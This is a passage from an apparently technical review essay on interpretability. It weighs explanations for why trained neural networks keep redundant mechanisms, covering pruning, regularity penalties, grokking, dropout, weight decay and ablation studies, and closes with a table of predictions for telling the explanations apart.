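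A direct way to look for leftovers is to remove near-copies and see what remains. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with networks that draw the same kinds of picture. They repeatedly compared the neurons within each layer, deleted one from each pair with nearly the same activity, and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns.

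They altered one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score was the share of weights that passed. Networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while those pruned by deleting near-copies scored at least 0.05 on each.

This is good evidence that ordinary training had left copies the network didn't need. It is less clear that an orderly solution already existed alongside them, because the order may have formed during the retraining. Do and colleagues got higher scores with an optimiser that reached a lower training loss, so some of the disorder may reflect incomplete training rather than a lack of pressure to remove it at the end of training.

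In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to minimise its usual loss plus a term that ordinary training lacks. This term is the error a second, small network makes when it compresses and reconstructs the main network's internal activity. To keep the second network from adapting to disordered activity, they trained it only on the activity it already reconstructed best.

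With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns. The penalty also made grokking happen earlier in a transformer learning division modulo 97. Combined with weight decay, it cut the median number of steps to grokking about twelvefold compared with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the reduction could exceed a hundredfold. Training on the task loss alone had therefore been slow to find the general method, as the persistence argument would suggest.

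However, the penalty targets irregularity rather than the number of mechanisms. In one version, the second network reconstructs each neuron's activity separately, so a hundred copies of one regular neuron would have the same average penalty as a single neuron. In the butterfly experiment, the penalty also began to act early, between steps 1,000 and 5,000 of 50,000, so the result doesn't show that the penalty could unify a network that had already settled into a fractured solution.

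The clearest counterexample to fracture in a language model is an addition circuit that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B in 2026. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the same 28 neurons in one layer handle ordinary sums and calculations with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. A fractured model should not reuse a mechanism across tasks like this. The circuit shows that pretraining can produce a shared mechanism, but not whether the model had separate ones first.

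### The heuristics hypothesis

In the essay that proposed heuristics as the basic unit of explanation, the author suggests that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes. On this view, planning and search also consist of heuristics, and a network generalises by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The author guesses that explaining one answer might take between a thousand and a million heuristics, and thinks, with less confidence, that learning enough of them could lead to human-level AI.

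On this view, redundancy needs no special explanation, because a network that learns many rules in parallel will sometimes learn similar ones at the same time. The author explains backup heads this way. The two-path calculation also produced redundancy, since paths that learned at equal speed both survived.

The author concedes that the hypothesis risks explaining too much, because a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation. Researchers also find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, which biases the evidence. The more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the resulting explanations. One commenter objected that simple heuristics don't guarantee this, since each logic gate in a computer is simple but the whole computer is not. The commenter proposed adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in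 the layers below. The author preferred to wait for more experiments.

A dispute about ciphers shows how hard the hypothesis is to test. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Language models decoded small shifts better than large ones, but their performance also peaked at 13, the most common shift in their training text. A second commenter attributed the peak to a heuristic and the advantage for small shifts to a general but error-prone procedure. The essay's author replied that the same pattern would appear if the model had a heuristic for moving a letter by one place and could chain it only a few times.

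The evidence on arithmetic is also ambiguous. A neuron that responds to even answers could be a heuristic, or it could be part of a general method that represents numbers on circles, one of which has a period of 2. Queloz and Beckmann warn that one crude rule doesn't show the whole method is unsound, because several crude rules can together give exact answers, as the two addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku do.

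### What the architecture allows

Using many local rules might also be close to the best that a given network can do. Commenters on the Othello report argued this on the grounds that a transformer can't reuse its finished representation of the board when it processes the next move. One of them considered alternatives, such as working out the upper half of the board before the lower half, but this would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half. A rule that applied anywhere on the board would also save little, because the network would still have to run it separately for every square.

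One of the report's authors agreed that the network might be near the optimum for its design. The commenter admitted not having thought very hard about alternatives, so this is only a plausibility argument. Another commenter suggested training a narrower network on a smaller but more varied set of games to see whether it would grok. If it found a compact method, that would be evidence against the architectural explanation.

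Experiments on other tasks confirm that architecture affects which mechanisms form. Do and colleagues found that, for each picture, their score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks. When they kept an evolved network's sparse wiring but trained its other weights from scratch, some of its internal patterns became symmetric again.

In Chou and Hoang's parity task, one-layer networks with one head almost never formed an attention head that served the full rule when the shortcut was right at least 70% of the time. With two heads and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, 9 of 30 networks formed such a head, but only one of the 30 solved the task. A one-layer network can therefore contain part of the mechanism for the full rule and still follow the shortcut.

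Mechanisms can also coexist easily in transformers, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the architecture allows redundancy but does not require it.

### Backups against noise

Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, so the loss rewards backup mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism supplies a margin of 8, and dropout removes the whole mechanism on a tenth of the training steps. On those steps the margin is zero and the error signal is 0.5, so the average signal available to a backup is about 0.05. Without dropout it would be 0.0003. The loss therefore rewards even an exact copy of the mechanism, which adds no new evidence. In practice, dropout removes scattered neurons and seldom a whole mechanism, so the real reward would be smaller.

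An experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers indirect support for the view that the loss rewards redundancy. Dropout cut the number of features in small networks by up to half, most of all in narrow networks. The proposed explanation is that each feature takes up several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with and without dropout, then tried to edit facts stored in some of them. Gradient-based editing worked better on models trained without dropout, while editing activations worked equally well on both. The researchers suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. They did not ablate components, which would have tested more directly for backup copies.

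Other results are evidence against dropout as a general explanation. McGrath and colleagues found layers compensating for one another in a model trained without it. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but its backup heads have other uses. In the crescent experiment, dropout did not make the network learn the second coordinate, and in modular addition with random answers, it helped remove the memorising neurons. Dropout can preserve a mechanism by rewarding copies of it, but it can also weaken a mechanism that depends on many neurons working together.

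### Predictions and tests

Each explanation implies something different about the redundant part of a network. Most of the entries below are inferences from how the explanations work rather than predictions their proponents have published.

| Explanation | Gradient reaching the redundant part | Overlap of errors | Longer training | Stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover | Close to zero | Can be complete | Little change | Removes the surplus |
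| Added evidence | Small, but supports it | Partial at most | Keeps mechanisms or adds more | Keeps useful ones and may add more |
| Learning order | Comes from the inputs each piece handles | Pieces handle different inputs | Little change unless something unifies them | Favours one shared piece |
| Architecture | Returns if a rule weakens | Rules cover different cases | Refines the rules | Lowers accuracy |
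| Noise in training | Large when the main part is off | Can be complete | Backups stay while the noise lasts | Removes backups if it outweighs the noise |

Small networks provide the best tests of weight decay, and the results conflict. Decay eliminated the first-symbol rule in the bracket networks, as the leftover explanation predicts. In modular addition, continued decay after grokking spread the computation over more dimensions. This is closer to what the added-evidence explanation predicts, although the extra dimensions may not be separate circuits.

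Strong weight decay can remove a mechanism that still lowers the loss slightly, if its gradient is too small relative to the decay. Removal therefore would not prove that a mechanism had been useless. The language-model studies mostly examined finished models or checkpoints from a single training run, so they don't show what more decay would have done.

With longer training, the first-layer heads in Pythia-1B largely stopped compensating for one another, but Pythia-6.9B continued to accumulate arithmetic rules, as expected if each rule adds evidence. Neither result is a fair test of whether redundancy is a leftover, because neither model had fully learned its task.

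Researchers could best distinguish added evidence from surplus copies by running each mechanism alone and checking how many of the same inputs they get wrong. Ablation studies usually measure how much performance drops when components are removed. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), which studied ten small transformers trained to sort, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The paper attributes the difference to redundant circuits compensating for one another. But the same difference could arise if the components do different jobs and each adds a little to the margin, because removing one may change no answers while removing all of them changes many.

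A search can also miss backups that exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* notes that its search could have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that works only on other kinds of text. A backup that adds evidence could take either form.

The most direct test of the persistence argument is to measure the gradient reaching a redundant mechanism, but the studies of arithmetic rules, Othello and backup heads did not do this. The sorting networks averaged only 71% accuracy, so unless they did far better on their training data, their error signal was still large when their components already overlapped. A vanished gradient therefore can't have caused the overlap, though it could preserve it later.
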